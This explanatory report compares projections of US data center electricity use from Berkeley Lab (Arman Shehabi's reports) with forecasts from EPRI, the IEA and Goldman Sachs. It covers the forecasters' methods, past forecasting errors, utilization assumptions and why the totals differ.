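# Arman Shehabi's projections of data center power demand compared with EPRI, IEA, Goldman Sachs and utility forecasts

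## What is being forecast, and why earlier alarms were wrong

Data centers are buildings or rooms that house the servers, storage drives and network equipment behind websites, cloud software and artificial intelligence. They use electricity to run that equipment and to cool it. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated in the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that US data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. Utilities, site developers and technology companies now base large investments on forecasts of how much this use will rise by 2028 or 2030, and the forecasts disagree widely.

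Arman Shehabi, a staff scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a US Department of Energy laboratory, leads its research on data center energy use. He co-wrote the laboratory's 2007 report to Congress on the subject and was lead author of its successors in 2016 and 2024. The 2024 report projected that US data centers would use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2028. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard et al., 2026), a June 2026 update that Shehabi co-wrote, projects 521 to 843 terawatt-hours for 2030. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the International Energy Agency (IEA), the investment bank Goldman Sachs, and utilities and grid operators have published competing forecasts. The figures differ partly because the forecasters disagree about the future and partly because they measure different things.

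### Terawatt-hours and gigawatts

A gigawatt (GW), one billion watts, measures power, which here means how fast a facility draws electricity at a given moment or how large its grid connection is. A terawatt-hour (TWh), one trillion watt-hours, measures energy, which here means how much electricity data centers use in a year. Berkeley Lab forecasts in TWh, while the industry tends to use megawatts and gigawatts of nameplate capacity. Smith (2025) warned in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a set of conference slides, that nameplate capacity may not match a facility's peak load and can't be converted directly into its electricity consumption.

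Converting annual energy use into power capacity takes two steps. The first is to divide by the 8,760 hours in a year, so the top of the 2024 range, 580 TWh, is an average draw of 66 GW. The second is to divide by capacity utilization, which is average draw as a share of the power data centers have arranged for. Data centers do not draw all of that power, because operators keep redundant equipment in reserve and need slack for maintenance. Shehabi and colleagues assumed 50% utilization, which turns 66 GW of average draw into 132 GW of capacity. The bottom of the range, 325 TWh, becomes 37 GW of average draw and 74 GW of capacity.

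The 50% utilization rate is uncertain. Smith and colleagues called the utilization of grid connections "not well documented" and noted that the industry is working to raise it. At 80%, the same 580 TWh would need only about 83 GW. Forecasts of 66 GW and 132 GW can therefore describe the same data centers, and the total of requested grid connections is little guide to consumption without the utilization rate.

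### Three ways of estimating

No official body meters the whole sector, so every national total comes from a model. In their 2024 report, Shehabi and colleagues drew on a 2022 review by Mytton and Ashtine to distinguish three approaches.

Berkeley Lab uses a bottom-up model, which starts with hardware. Analysts use annual server shipments to work out how many servers are still switched on (the installed base). They multiply the number of each type by its average power draw, do the same for storage and network equipment, and add the results. Then they multiply the total by power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.5 means that for every kilowatt-hour its computing equipment uses, the facility uses another half a kilowatt-hour for cooling, power conversion and lighting.

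The method shows which equipment is responsible for a change, but it needs a great deal of data, much of it bought from market analysts. Signed contracts make shipment forecasts fairly reliable in the near term, but a few years out, the modelers are guessing what kinds of chips companies will buy and how hard they will run them.

Top-down models start with measured totals, such as a telecom operator's electricity bills or national statistics, and scale them by demand for a service, usually data volume. They take little effort and use real measurements, but they don't show what makes up the total. If new servers do twice the work for the same power, a model that ties electricity to data traffic won't account for the improvement. Mytton and Ashtine found only one study among 46 that relied on this approach alone.

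Extrapolation takes a base year's consumption and applies a growth rate. Any error in the base carries into the forecast, and small differences in the rate compound. From 176 TWh in 2023, growth of 13% a year gives about 325 TWh in 2028, while 27% a year gives about 580. Those totals are the two ends of the Berkeley Lab range, so an analyst's choice of rate determines where in that range the forecast falls.

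Shehabi and colleagues judged their own method the most robust. The history gives that judgment a good deal of support but doesn't fully confirm it.

### From half the grid to a flat decade

In May 1999 *Forbes* published an article by Peter Huber and Mark Mills titled "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". The text appears in Mills and Lovins (1999), *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*, a compilation of the correspondence that followed. Huber and Mills estimated that the internet used 290 TWh, about 8% of US electricity, and that all computing, including the manufacture of chips and computers, used about 13%. They called it reasonable to project that half the grid would power the digital economy within a decade. Lovins, an energy analyst at Rocky Mountain Institute, objected to both the numbers and the sponsor of Mills's research, which he described as a group that existed to promote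 coal.

Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues at Berkeley Lab checked Mills's inputs one by one in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA* (1999). He had assumed that a personal computer and its accessories used 1,000 watts, when 200 watts was already a generous estimate. He had also assumed 250 kilowatts for every mainframe, including cooling, while they calculated about 19. And he had mistaken the number of websites for the number of web servers, although one server can host dozens of sites. Correcting the server count and the power per machine cut the estimate for web servers from 52 TWh to about 2. Overall, the estimate for the internet fell by a factor of about eight.

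The memo did not address future growth. *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’* (Koomey, 2000) did, and estimated that all office, telecommunications and network equipment, including the power used to manufacture it, accounted for about 3% of US electricity rather than 13%. Koomey also noted that national retail electricity sales had grown by 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 but by only 2.1% a year since then, when the internet was spreading fastest. If Mills had been right, sales growth would have accelerated.

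The best-known alarm was wrong from the start because its estimate of electricity use at the time was four times too high. No growth rate could have made the resulting forecast correct.

The next alarm had a much better basis, because data center electricity use rose by nearly 90% from 2000 to 2005. In *Data center energy use will spike in the next three years*, a 2025 podcast from the rural lender CoBank, Shehabi recalled that people thought that if use had doubled in five years, it would keep doubling, and after 20 years data centers would take more than half of the country's electricity. Congress asked for a rigorous study, and Berkeley Lab began building its bottom-up model to provide one.

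In *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency*, Brown, Masanet and colleagues (2007), including Shehabi, estimated that US data centers used 61 TWh in 2006, which was 1.5% of US electricity and more than double the level of 2000. They expected use to nearly double again within five years, to nearly 100 TWh, if current trends continued. But in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2016) found that use grew only 24% from 2005 to 2010 and about 4% from 2010 to 2014, when it stood at 70 TWh.

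The central projection from Berkeley Lab's own bottom-up model was far too high, partly because it relied on a forecast of server numbers made before the financial crisis, which cut purchases sharply in 2009. The 2007 report also included scenarios with better efficiency. Because the model separated the hardware from how people ran it, one of these scenarios could assume improved operation, and it came closest to a later estimate for 2010.

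Data center power demand had stopped doubling by the time the 2016 report came out, but Shehabi said in a Berkeley Lab release (2016) that the five-year doubling was "still commonly believed to this day".

Four years later, Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) extended the argument to the world in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*. They argued that extrapolations from demand for data services overlooked simultaneous efficiency gains. Koomey (2020), one of the co-authors, summarized the numbers in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*. From 2010 to 2018, compute instances (virtual machines, a rough measure of computing output) rose to 6.5 times their starting level, internet traffic through data centers rose 11-fold, and installed storage capacity rose 26-fold. Electricity use rose 6%, from 194 TWh to 205 TWh. A forecast that scaled electricity use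 with traffic would have exceeded 2,000 TWh.

The authors did not promise that this would last. They thought further efficiency gains could offset one more doubling of computing demand after 2018, and Masanet warned in UC Santa Barbara's *The World's Data Plan* of "a possible sharp rise in energy use later this decade".

### What kept electricity use flat

Much of the saving came from cutting waste that was easy to find. Most servers in the 2000s were idle most of the time, and an idle server still drew most of the power a busy one did. The figures in the 2016 report allow a rough calculation. A typical server drew at most about 330 watts, and the 2007 study had assumed that an idle one drew 67% of its maximum, or 221 watts. A server running at 10% of its computing capacity would therefore draw about 232 watts, and five would draw 1,160. One server doing the same work at 50% of capacity would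 draw about 276 watts, roughly three-quarters less.

Virtualization, software that lets many customers' programs share one physical machine, made that possible. It raised server utilization, the average computing load as a share of the maximum. Manufacturers also reduced idle power. Shehabi and colleagues expected even the worst servers to idle at 44% of maximum power by 2020, which would cut the power draw of the consolidated server in the example to about 238 watts.

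Cooling also improved. Many operators had blown cold air through the whole room, but better ones separated hot air from cold, used outside air when the weather allowed, or cooled with liquid. The gains were uneven because companies seldom rebuild a working cooling plant. The 2016 report still assumed a PUE of 2.5 for an ordinary server room in 2014, compared with 1.2 for a "hyperscale" facility, one of the warehouse-sized sites that companies such as Google and Amazon run.

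This gap is why the move to the cloud mattered so much. A computing job that moved from a company's back room to a hyperscale site needed less than half the total electricity, even on an identical server. It also usually ran on a busier server, with average utilization assumed to be 45% in hyperscale centers and 10% in companies' own. Nearly all the growth in server shipments after 2010 went to hyperscale sites.

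Shehabi and colleagues estimated the combined effect by calculating how much electricity data centers would have used if server utilization, idle power, PUE and the efficiency of drives and network ports had all stayed at their 2010 levels. Data centers would have needed more than 600 TWh of additional electricity over the decade to 2020. They were projected to use a little over 70 TWh a year.

Efficiency was only part of the reason earlier alarms were wrong. Growth in annual server shipments also slowed, from 15% a year between 2000 and 2005 to 5% over the next five years and 3% after 2010. Virtualization explains some of the slowdown, but so does the recession, and forecasters cannot count on another recession to slow growth.

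### The end of the flat years

Shehabi (2025) compared the three Berkeley Lab reports in *2024 U.S. Data Center Energy Use Report*, his slides for a February 2025 Environmental Law Institute webinar. Under the 2007 report, which came after energy use had doubled, he wrote "Continuation? Another doubling by 2011?" Under the 2016 report, which came after several flat years, he wrote "Continuation? Remaining flat to 2020?" Neither trend continued, and he labeled the slides that followed "Turning points".

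US data centers' electricity use began climbing again around 2017, after holding at about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016. It reached 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that it grew about 7% a year from 2014 to 2018 and 18% a year from 2018 to 2023. Conventional servers contributed, but the main new cause was accelerated servers, which use specialized chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) and do most AI work. On these figures, US consumption was already rising in the last two years of the period for which Masanet and colleagues reported near-flat use worldwide.

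PUE kept falling as cooling and other overhead shrank from 40% of data center electricity in 2014 to 30% in 2023. So the earlier efficiency measures were still working, but new hardware increased electricity use faster than they reduced it.

Shehabi expects efficiency to catch up with demand again eventually, but not soon. He told the CoBank audience that he did not expect the steep rise to 2028 to continue at the same pace for another five years, because AI chips are expensive to run and their owners have a strong incentive to economize, as owners did after the growth of the 2000s. Asked about DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had trained a competitive AI model with unusually little computing, he replied that an operator who could train a model with a third of the power would not switch off the other two-thirds of the equipment. "They're going to do three times as much training." In his February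 2025 slides, he makes the same point about GPUs, whose efficiency gains currently go into larger models, and adds that the earlier turning points depended on identifying waste. AI servers in constant use have less waste to eliminate than the idle servers of 2005 did.

The 2016 report is the clearest example of a careful forecast that aged badly. Its "Current Trends" scenario had data center consumption rising from 70 TWh in 2014 to 73 TWh in 2020. In 2024, Shehabi and colleagues lowered Berkeley Lab's estimate for 2014 to 58 TWh, because they had since received lower shipment figures and modeled cooling as more efficient. Their 2016 bottom-up model had also extrapolated the wattage of the largest servers at a fixed percentage a year, which resulted in machines that used more power than any they later saw on the market.

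The 2016 projection was too low, whereas the 2007 team had projected a doubling that never happened. Consumption in 2018 had already passed the 2016 team's figure for 2020, and from 2018 to 2020 it was higher than in the Current Trends scenario and all the scenarios that assumed even greater efficiency. None of the team's scenarios included the rise of AI, so it projected a plateau that ended within about a year.

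## Forecasts from chip and server shipments: Berkeley Lab and the IEA

After its 2016 projection missed the rise of AI, Berkeley Lab kept its bottom-up model and changed the data that went into it. In the June 2026 update, Shehabi and colleagues give the equations, beginning with the installed base:

Installed base = last year's installed base + shipments − retirements

They assume that every server runs for a fixed number of years. If the lifetime is five years, this year's retirements equal the shipments of five years ago.

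Then they estimate how much power each type of server draws. Rated power is the maximum on the manufacturer's specification sheet. A busy accelerated server draws somewhat less than that (its operational power), and an idle one draws a fraction of it. The average over a year depends on server utilization:

Average power = (utilization × operational power) + ((1 − utilization) × idle power)

The last step turns power into energy:

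Annual electricity = installed base × average power × 8,760 hours × PUE

Buildings that house AI equipment had an estimated PUE of 1.145 in 2024, compared with a national average of 1.45, mainly because they use liquid cooling.

### One AI server

Suppose an AI server used for inference (running a trained model to answer users' requests) is rated at 10 kilowatts and draws 7 when busy. These are round numbers for illustration. Shehabi and colleagues assume that in 2030 such a server will be busy 20% of the time and draw 20% of its rated power when idle. It would then average 3.0 kilowatts, with 1.4 from busy time and 1.6 from idle time. With a PUE of 1.14, that comes to about 30,000 kilowatt-hours a year.

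If idle power and utilization both rise to 30%, the average becomes 2.1 plus 2.1, or 4.2 kilowatts, and the same machine uses about 42,000 kilowatt-hours a year, 40% more than before. Raising idle power alone gives an average of 3.8 kilowatts and raising utilization alone gives 3.5, so idle power accounts for more of the increase.

Assuming higher idle power makes much less difference for a server that trains models, because it is seldom idle. At the assumed 80% utilization, it averages 6.0 kilowatts, and the higher idle power raises that only to 6.2. Berkeley Lab expects training to use about 20% of AI server power in 2030 and inference the rest. With those weights, the average in this example rises from 3.6 to 4.6 kilowatts, or 28%, which matches the increase that Shehabi and colleagues report for all AI servers.

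### The 2024 range

For the 2024 report, Shehabi and colleagues varied three assumptions about the years after 2023: how many GPUs would ship, given demand and manufacturing capacity; how hard operators would run their AI servers; and which cooling systems operators would choose and how efficient those would be. The lowest values together gave 325 TWh in 2028, or 6.7% of US electricity, and the highest gave 580 TWh, or 12.0%.

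The team chose no central value. About 450 TWh is the midpoint between two combinations of extremes, but nothing in the method made it the most likely outcome. Readers also could not tell which of the three assumptions mattered most.

The forecast stopped at 2028 because chip orders extend only six months to two years ahead, and its last years relied on analysts' expectations. Jeff Johnston, who hosts the CoBank podcast, said this uncertainty had limited Shehabi's team to a three-year outlook. The 2026 update goes to 2030 and is just as uncertain. Its server data contain forecasts only to 2029, so the team extrapolated the final year.

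### The 2026 update

Shehabi and colleagues lowered the starting point in the update, estimating that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. That is at the low end of the 2024 report's projections for that year. Use grew 14% from 2023, so the revised figure for 2023 must be about 168 TWh, down from 176.

In the Reference Case, consumption then grows 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, reaching about 300 TWh. It rises to 464 TWh in 2028, near the middle of the earlier range, and 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity. Data centers would account for a third of the growth in US electricity use from 2024 to 2030.

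Four sensitivity scenarios each change one part of the Reference Case, and this time readers can see what each assumption is worth.

| Scenario | Change from the Reference Case | Electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidated Deployment | 15% fewer GPUs and custom AI chips | 578 TWh |
| Low Accelerator Lifetime | AI servers last 4 years instead of 5 | 590 TWh |
| Reference Case | None | 649 TWh |
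| High ASIC | 15% more custom AI chips | 664 TWh |
| High Inference Energy | Idle power and inference utilization at 30% instead of 20% | 782 TWh |

The largest change comes from how operators run their servers. The High Inference Energy scenario adds 133 TWh with the same chips, so it needs no additional grid capacity. The Reference Case requires 148 GW of grid connections at 50% capacity utilization, and in the High Inference Energy scenario utilization of those connections would rise to about 60%.

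The outer range of 521 to 843 TWh, or 9.5% to 15.3% of US electricity, again combines all the low values at one end and all the high values at the other. Shehabi and colleagues call it a "stress test" and think it unlikely that every factor would reach its extreme at once. The range is somewhat narrower relative to its size than the 2024 one, even though it covers a later year. This is partly because the team no longer varied PUE or the power of a busy AI server, since it now has measurements or simulations of these that it considers reliable.

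### Fewer chips, more power, less use

The new totals reflect several large revisions that partly offset each other. The market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC) supplies most of the shipment data. Its recent forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 are as much as half the earlier ones, but its forecasts of revenue from those chips have risen substantially. Companies are buying fewer units, but each is more expensive and more powerful.

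A count of chips is therefore a poor guide to electricity use. IDC's analysts told Berkeley Lab that they forecast high-end GPUs in units of one Nvidia chip, the B300, based on how much silicon each GPU contains. Power rises with silicon area, so a future chip with twice the B300's silicon would count as two. On this basis, annual shipments of AI chips grow from about 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030, and the installed base of accelerated servers grows from 4.2 million to nearly 19 million.

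The revision to inference lowered the forecast. In 2024, Shehabi and colleagues had assumed that servers doing inference ran at 40% utilization. Industry experts later told them that operators buy enough servers for the busiest hours and that much of this equipment is underused otherwise. The team now assumes that utilization rises to only 20% by 2030. In the example above, the change cuts the average draw of an inference server from 4.0 kilowatts to 3.0. The team also shortened the assumed life of AI servers from 5.7 years to 5, which reduces the number running at once. Another change raised the forecast by counting custom AI chips that companies such as Google and Meta design for themselves, which the 2024 report had omitted.

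### Weak points

The model depends on proprietary market data, so outsiders without access cannot reproduce its results. The data are also estimates. Analysts divide forecast revenue from AI chips by an assumed average price to get the number of units. They have even less information about custom chips, because manufacturers seldom disclose how many they sell to each customer.

IDC also uses its worldwide total for custom chips as its US total, and Berkeley Lab did the same, although Google rents out such chips in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Shehabi and colleagues found no data to correct this. The 15% cut in Consolidated Deployment partly accounts for it.

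The scenarios may also underestimate idle power. Measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory support the 20% figure, and a hardware architect at a chip manufacturer confirmed it. But other experts thought commercial operators might keep servers in a more active state so that they respond faster, with idle power of up to 50%. None of the scenarios goes above 30%. At 50%, the inference server in the example would average 5.4 kilowatts, so electricity use could exceed 843 TWh.

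The most important omission, by contrast, biases the forecast upward. The team did not model limits from grid power, regulation or supply chains beyond those the market analysts had already built into their shipment forecasts. The model assumes that every server a company buys is running, so if a data center waits two years for its grid connection, the forecast is too high for those two years.

### The IEA's lower forecast

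The IEA uses much the same method for the whole world. The Base Case in its *Energy and AI* (April 2025) follows industry projections of server shipments to 2028 and continues the trend to 2030. It projects that data centers' worldwide electricity consumption will rise from 415 TWh in 2024 to about 945 TWh in 2030.

The IEA modeled three other cases alongside the Base Case. In Headwinds, companies adopt AI more slowly and local bottlenecks delay construction, so the 2030 total is about 670 TWh. In High Efficiency, better software and hardware meet the same demand as in the Base Case with about 800 TWh. In Lift-Off, stronger adoption and fewer constraints raise the total to more than 1,260 TWh. The IEA also estimated that about 20% of the data center capacity added in the Base Case was at risk of delay.

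The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of the same report, projects that US data center electricity use will grow by about 240 TWh, or 130%, from 2024 to 2030. This implies about 185 TWh in 2024 and 425 TWh in 2030. Berkeley Lab puts the IEA's 2030 figure at about 430 TWh, which is below its own range for that year. In Berkeley Lab's Reference Case, US data centers pass that level by 2028.

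A year later, the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) barely changed the projection for worldwide data center electricity use, putting it at 485 TWh in 2025 and 950 TWh in 2030. Five technology companies had spent more than $400 billion in 2025 and expected to spend 75% more in 2026, but the IEA kept its projection because supply bottlenecks had also worsened. Gas turbines, transformers and grid connections were in short supply, and the IEA expected a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need to last at least through 2027. It considered its more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely than before.

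### Checking the starting point

The two forecasts start at similar levels for 2024, 192 and 185 TWh. But both rely on shipment data, so their agreement is weak evidence that those levels are right.

In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, published in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues estimated electricity use from data on individual buildings. They identified 403 hyperscale facilities, checked them against satellite images, and multiplied each site's power capacity by the hours in a year and an assumed capacity utilization. The sites averaged 39.9 MW of capacity, for a total of about 16 GW. At the central assumption of 58% utilization, the sites used 82 TWh from May 2024 to April 2025, or 1.8% of US electricity. Assumptions from 48% to 70% gave 68 to 99 TWh.

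The study omits smaller data centers and 272 of the 675 hyperscale sites the researchers initially found, because they lacked usable data for those 272. If the missing sites were as large as the others, the total would be about 137 TWh. Guidi and colleagues derived a figure of roughly 120 TWh for all US hyperscale sites from the IEA's report. Both figures are consistent with a national total of 192 TWh, but they would also be consistent with 170 or 220 TWh. The study therefore makes a large error in the starting point unlikely but doesn't establish the exact level.

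It does not help with the assumptions about AI servers, because the researchers could not tell AI computing from other work at the same site. They had no meter readings either, so they had to assume the utilization. The figures are also becoming dated. Guidi told *Newsweek* that consumption could already be substantially larger in 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *America's biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries*).

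### Why similar methods end so far apart

Since the starting points agree, the gap of about 220 TWh in 2030 must come from different growth rates. The IEA's US figures imply growth of about 15% a year from 2024, and Berkeley Lab's Reference Case implies more than 22%.

Assumptions about how servers are run do not seem to explain the difference between the two forecasts. The IEA puts idle power in modern servers at around 35% of rated power and utilization in hyperscale centers at up to 50%. Neither figure is specific to AI, but both are higher than Berkeley Lab's assumptions for AI inference. On their own, they would make the IEA's forecast higher than Berkeley Lab's.

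The number and power of AI servers explain much more. According to the IEA, accelerated servers used about 62 TWh in 2024, or 15% of data center electricity worldwide, and their consumption will grow 30% a year. That gives roughly 300 TWh in 2030. In Berkeley Lab's Reference Case, AI servers use about 357 TWh, or 55% of the US total. Berkeley Lab thus expects AI servers in the United States to use more electricity than the IEA expected accelerated servers to use worldwide, though Berkeley Lab's category is slightly broader because it includes some AI servers without accelerator chips.

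Shehabi and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about shipments. Theirs are more recent, since the IEA's first report came out in April 2025 and Berkeley Lab used data from the end of that year, after IDC had sharply raised its revenue forecasts. But newer data cannot fully explain the difference, because the IEA looked at the market again in 2026 and kept its worldwide total. If US data centers used 649 of the world's 950 TWh in 2030, about 300 TWh would be left for all other countries. Data centers in those countries used about 230 TWh in 2024, and in 2025 the IEA expected China alone to add 175 TWh. The two central forecasts can therefore both be right only if growth outside the United States is far weaker than the IEA thought.

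The remaining difference is whether companies can get power for the equipment they order. The IEA allows for bottlenecks and Berkeley Lab largely does not, so 649 TWh is best treated as a forecast that assumes substations are built on time. Overcounted custom chips may also inflate that figure, though not by enough to close the gap. In Consolidated Deployment, cutting all AI chips by 15% removes 71 TWh, and at that rate it would take a cut of about 45% to reach the IEA's figure.

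The IEA's path could also prove too low. The agency reported that electricity use in AI-focused data centers grew 50% in 2025, yet it expects that use only to triple by 2030, which is about 25% a year. It expects this slowdown because some bottlenecks, such as the need for new transmission lines, take years to relieve, according to *Powering the Digital Economy*, a set of IEA slides (Kauf, 2026). The two forecasts should diverge early, because Berkeley Lab's Reference Case has US consumption rising by almost 70 TWh in 2026, about as much as the IEA's path implies for the whole world.

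### Efficiency gains and growth after 2028

Neither forecast assumes that more efficient AI will reduce electricity use before 2030, and Shehabi's response to the news about the Chinese company DeepSeek explains why. He said operators would use any savings to train more. He told the CoBank audience that DeepSeek's methods did not change his projections, and pointed out that the gains seemed to apply to training, not inference.

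The argument is strongest where the equipment is already in place and its owner wants more computing than it can supply. Training fits that description better than inference, which depends on how many requests users send and which Berkeley Lab expects to take up most AI server power. But even for inference, savings may not come quickly, because a server in the model still draws most of its power when it does much less work. If software improvements cut the computing needed for inference by two-thirds and demand did not grow, utilization of the server in the example would fall from 20% to about 7%. Its average draw would fall by less than a quarter, from 3.0 kilowatts to 2.3, unless the operator switched machines off.

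Recent experience also favors Shehabi's view. The IEA found that energy use per AI task had fallen at least tenfold a year, while total data center consumption grew 17% in 2025. People used AI more, and for harder work. Video generation and multi-step tasks done by AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

Shehabi expects gains like DeepSeek's to help slow growth in power demand after 2028, since the company had limited computing power and found a way to do more with it. In the CoBank podcast, he said custom chips might also help, and compared them with Bitcoin mining, which moved from ordinary processors to GPUs and then to specialized chips. But by his account, Bitcoin miners moved to faster chips to earn more, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

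In the 2026 update, growth slows from about 24% a year between 2026 and 2028 to about 18% a year between 2028 and 2030, although consumption rises by more in the second period (about 185 TWh) than in the first (about 160 TWh). The IEA is less confident than Shehabi that the pace will ease. It says demand could be even higher after 2030, once manufacturers have had time to expand the supply of chips and electrical equipment.

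## Forecasts from growth rates and project lists: EPRI and Goldman Sachs

Berkeley Lab and the IEA build their totals from hardware. EPRI, a nonprofit research organization that works with electric companies, began with a much simpler method. *Powering Intelligence*, its May 2024 white paper, took 152 TWh as US data center consumption in 2023 and extended it to 2030 at four possible growth rates.

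| Growth per year | Where the rate came from | Electricity in 2030 | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | A forecast of the industry's financial growth by the data company Statista | 196 TWh | 4.6% |
| 5% | An expert assessment that EPRI commissioned | 214 TWh | 5.0% |
| 10% | An estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey and a second commissioned assessment | 296 TWh | 6.8% |
| 15% | A commissioned assessment that assumed rapid AI growth and limited efficiency gains | 404 TWh | 9.1% |

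In EPRI's top case, seven years of 15% annual growth raise consumption from 152 TWh to roughly 404 TWh in 2030. That is below the midpoint of the range Shehabi's team at Berkeley Lab projected for 2028, which is about 450 TWh. EPRI's top case for 2028 is 306 TWh, less than the bottom of Berkeley Lab's range.

The starting point explains part of the gap. At the time, Berkeley Lab's estimate for 2023 was 176 TWh, and 15% annual growth from that figure gives 354 TWh in 2028, which is within Berkeley Lab's range. EPRI's evidence was also older. Its researchers surveyed their sources in November 2023, and Statista had made its forecast before the release of ChatGPT. Cryptocurrency mining does not explain the gap, because both studies exclude it.

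EPRI raised the rates within five months. Its October report, *Powering Data Centers* (2024), used annual growth rates of 6%, 12% and 18%, which put data centers at 5% to 11% of US electricity in 2030. EPRI also began to count cryptocurrency mining. The researchers chose the rates to represent different degrees of slowdown from recent growth and warned readers not to treat the scenarios as predictions.

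### From growth rates to project lists

In February 2026, EPRI switched to forecasting from state-level data it had collected on data centers that were operating, under construction or announced. It assumed that a certain share of the projects at each stage would be running by 2030. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) lists the shares.

| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
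|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

EPRI projects that consumption will rise from 177–192 TWh in 2024 to 380–790 TWh in 2030. The midpoint, 585 TWh, is about 10% below Berkeley Lab's Reference Case of 649 TWh. EPRI considers its new range roughly consistent, through 2028, with Berkeley Lab's 2024 report. Because EPRI counted buildings and Berkeley Lab counted chips, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two forecasts that both use shipment data. The two forecasts are still not fully independent, because the same few companies order most of the chips and announce many of the largest sites.

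The result depends heavily on the completion shares, which are assumptions. "There's a lot of uncertainty about how much of this actually gets completed," EPRI's Thomas Wilson told E&E News. Marshall (2026), in *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*, also reported an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that about a third of the data centers due to open in 2026 might be late or never open. EPRI's scenarios only require a site to be running by 2030, so a year's delay would affect them if the site was due in late 2029 but not if it was due in 2026.

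EPRI's researchers also had to convert capacity into energy, which matters almost as much. In *Powering Intelligence*, a short brief on the study, Blanford, Wilson and colleagues put the capacity of US data centers at 35–44 GW in 2024 and 56–132 GW in 2030, counting only computing equipment. In the low scenario, capacity therefore grows by at most 60%, but electricity use about doubles.

That can happen only if data centers use more of their capacity. Dividing EPRI's energy totals by the hours in a year gives the average draw, including cooling, which was between 46% and 63% of computing capacity in 2024. In 2030 this ratio is 77% in the low scenario and 68% in the high one. A likely reason is that new sites take several years to fill with equipment, so fast construction leaves many partly empty. This would also explain why the ratio is lower in the high scenario, which has more new sites.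 If the ratio stayed at 63%, electricity use in 2030 would be about 310 TWh in the low scenario and about 730 TWh in the high one.

The difference between capacity and draw also explains why EPRI's gigawatt figures seem to conflict. The EPRI slides *Climate Considerations in the Era of AI* (Scott, 2026) give 45 GW for the low scenario and 94 GW for the high one. These are close to the average draw that 380 and 790 TWh imply (43 and 90 GW), whereas the 56 and 132 GW figures describe how much equipment the same data centers could hold.

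### How much EPRI's forecast rose

In *Powering Intelligence 2026*, Wilson, Blanford and colleagues (2026) describe the new range as 60% higher than "prior EPRI scenarios" and attribute the increase to faster data center development.

Both ends of the range nearly doubled from May 2024, an increase much larger than 60%. The bottom rose from 196 to 380 TWh and the top from 404 to 790 TWh. The 60% figure fits the October 2024 scenarios better. In that paper, EPRI put 2023 consumption at about 4% of US electricity, or roughly 160 TWh. Growth of 6% to 18% a year would bring this to about 240 to 510 TWh in 2030, and the new range is 55% to 60% higher.

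Cryptocurrency mining accounts for some of the change since May 2024. EPRI had estimated that mining used about 110 TWh worldwide in 2022, and it cited data showing that the US had 38% of Bitcoin computing after a surge in 2021. If the US share of electricity was similar, American miners used about 40 TWh. That is roughly a tenth of the increase in the top scenario, so mining does not explain most of the increase.

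Berkeley Lab's estimate of 192 TWh for 2024 excludes cryptocurrency mining, while EPRI's estimate of 177–192 TWh includes it. Subtracting 40 TWh for mining would lower EPRI's estimate for ordinary data centers to about 137–152 TWh, so the two organizations may disagree about present consumption more than their totals suggest.

### Why percentage shares mislead

Many news reports give these forecasts as shares of US electricity. By that measure, EPRI's high scenario, at 17%, exceeds the top of Berkeley Lab's range, at 15.3%. In terawatt-hours, Berkeley Lab's figure is higher, at 843 TWh compared with about 790 TWh for EPRI (roughly 800 TWh in Berkeley Lab's comparison of the forecasts).

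EPRI and Berkeley Lab calculate data centers' share of electricity use from different national totals. EPRI's figures imply that the country will use about 4,650 TWh in 2030, and Berkeley Lab's imply about 5,500 TWh. Shehabi and colleagues took their total from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). They calculate that electricity use outside data centers grows by 24% from 2024 to 2030 in NERC's forecast. EPRI's May 2024 paper assumed growth of 1% a year.

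EPRI's high scenario would be about 14% of Berkeley Lab's total for US electricity, and 843 TWh would be about 18% of EPRI's total. A forecaster can thus raise or lower data centers' share by several percentage points by changing only the assumptions about factories, heating and electric cars.

### Goldman Sachs

Several research teams at Goldman Sachs have published forecasts, some for the world and some for the United States. Some of the figures are for energy and others for power or capacity.

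| Published | Scope | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | World | Electricity use up 160% from 2023 to 2030 |
| April 2024 | United States | Growth of 15% a year from 2023 to 2030 |
| February 2025 | World | Power demand up by as much as 165% from 2023 to 2030 |
| December 2025 | World | Up 175% from 2023 to 2030 |
| March 2026 | World | Up 220% from 2023 to 2030 |
| May 2026 | United States | Power demand up from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027 |

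The first forecast, from Davenport, Singer and colleagues' *AI, data centers and the coming US power demand surge* (2024), is the best documented. They expected worldwide data center electricity use, excluding cryptocurrency, to rise by about 650 TWh by 2030. That implies growth from roughly 400 TWh to about 1,050 TWh. Growth was 80% in their pessimistic case and 240% in their optimistic case.

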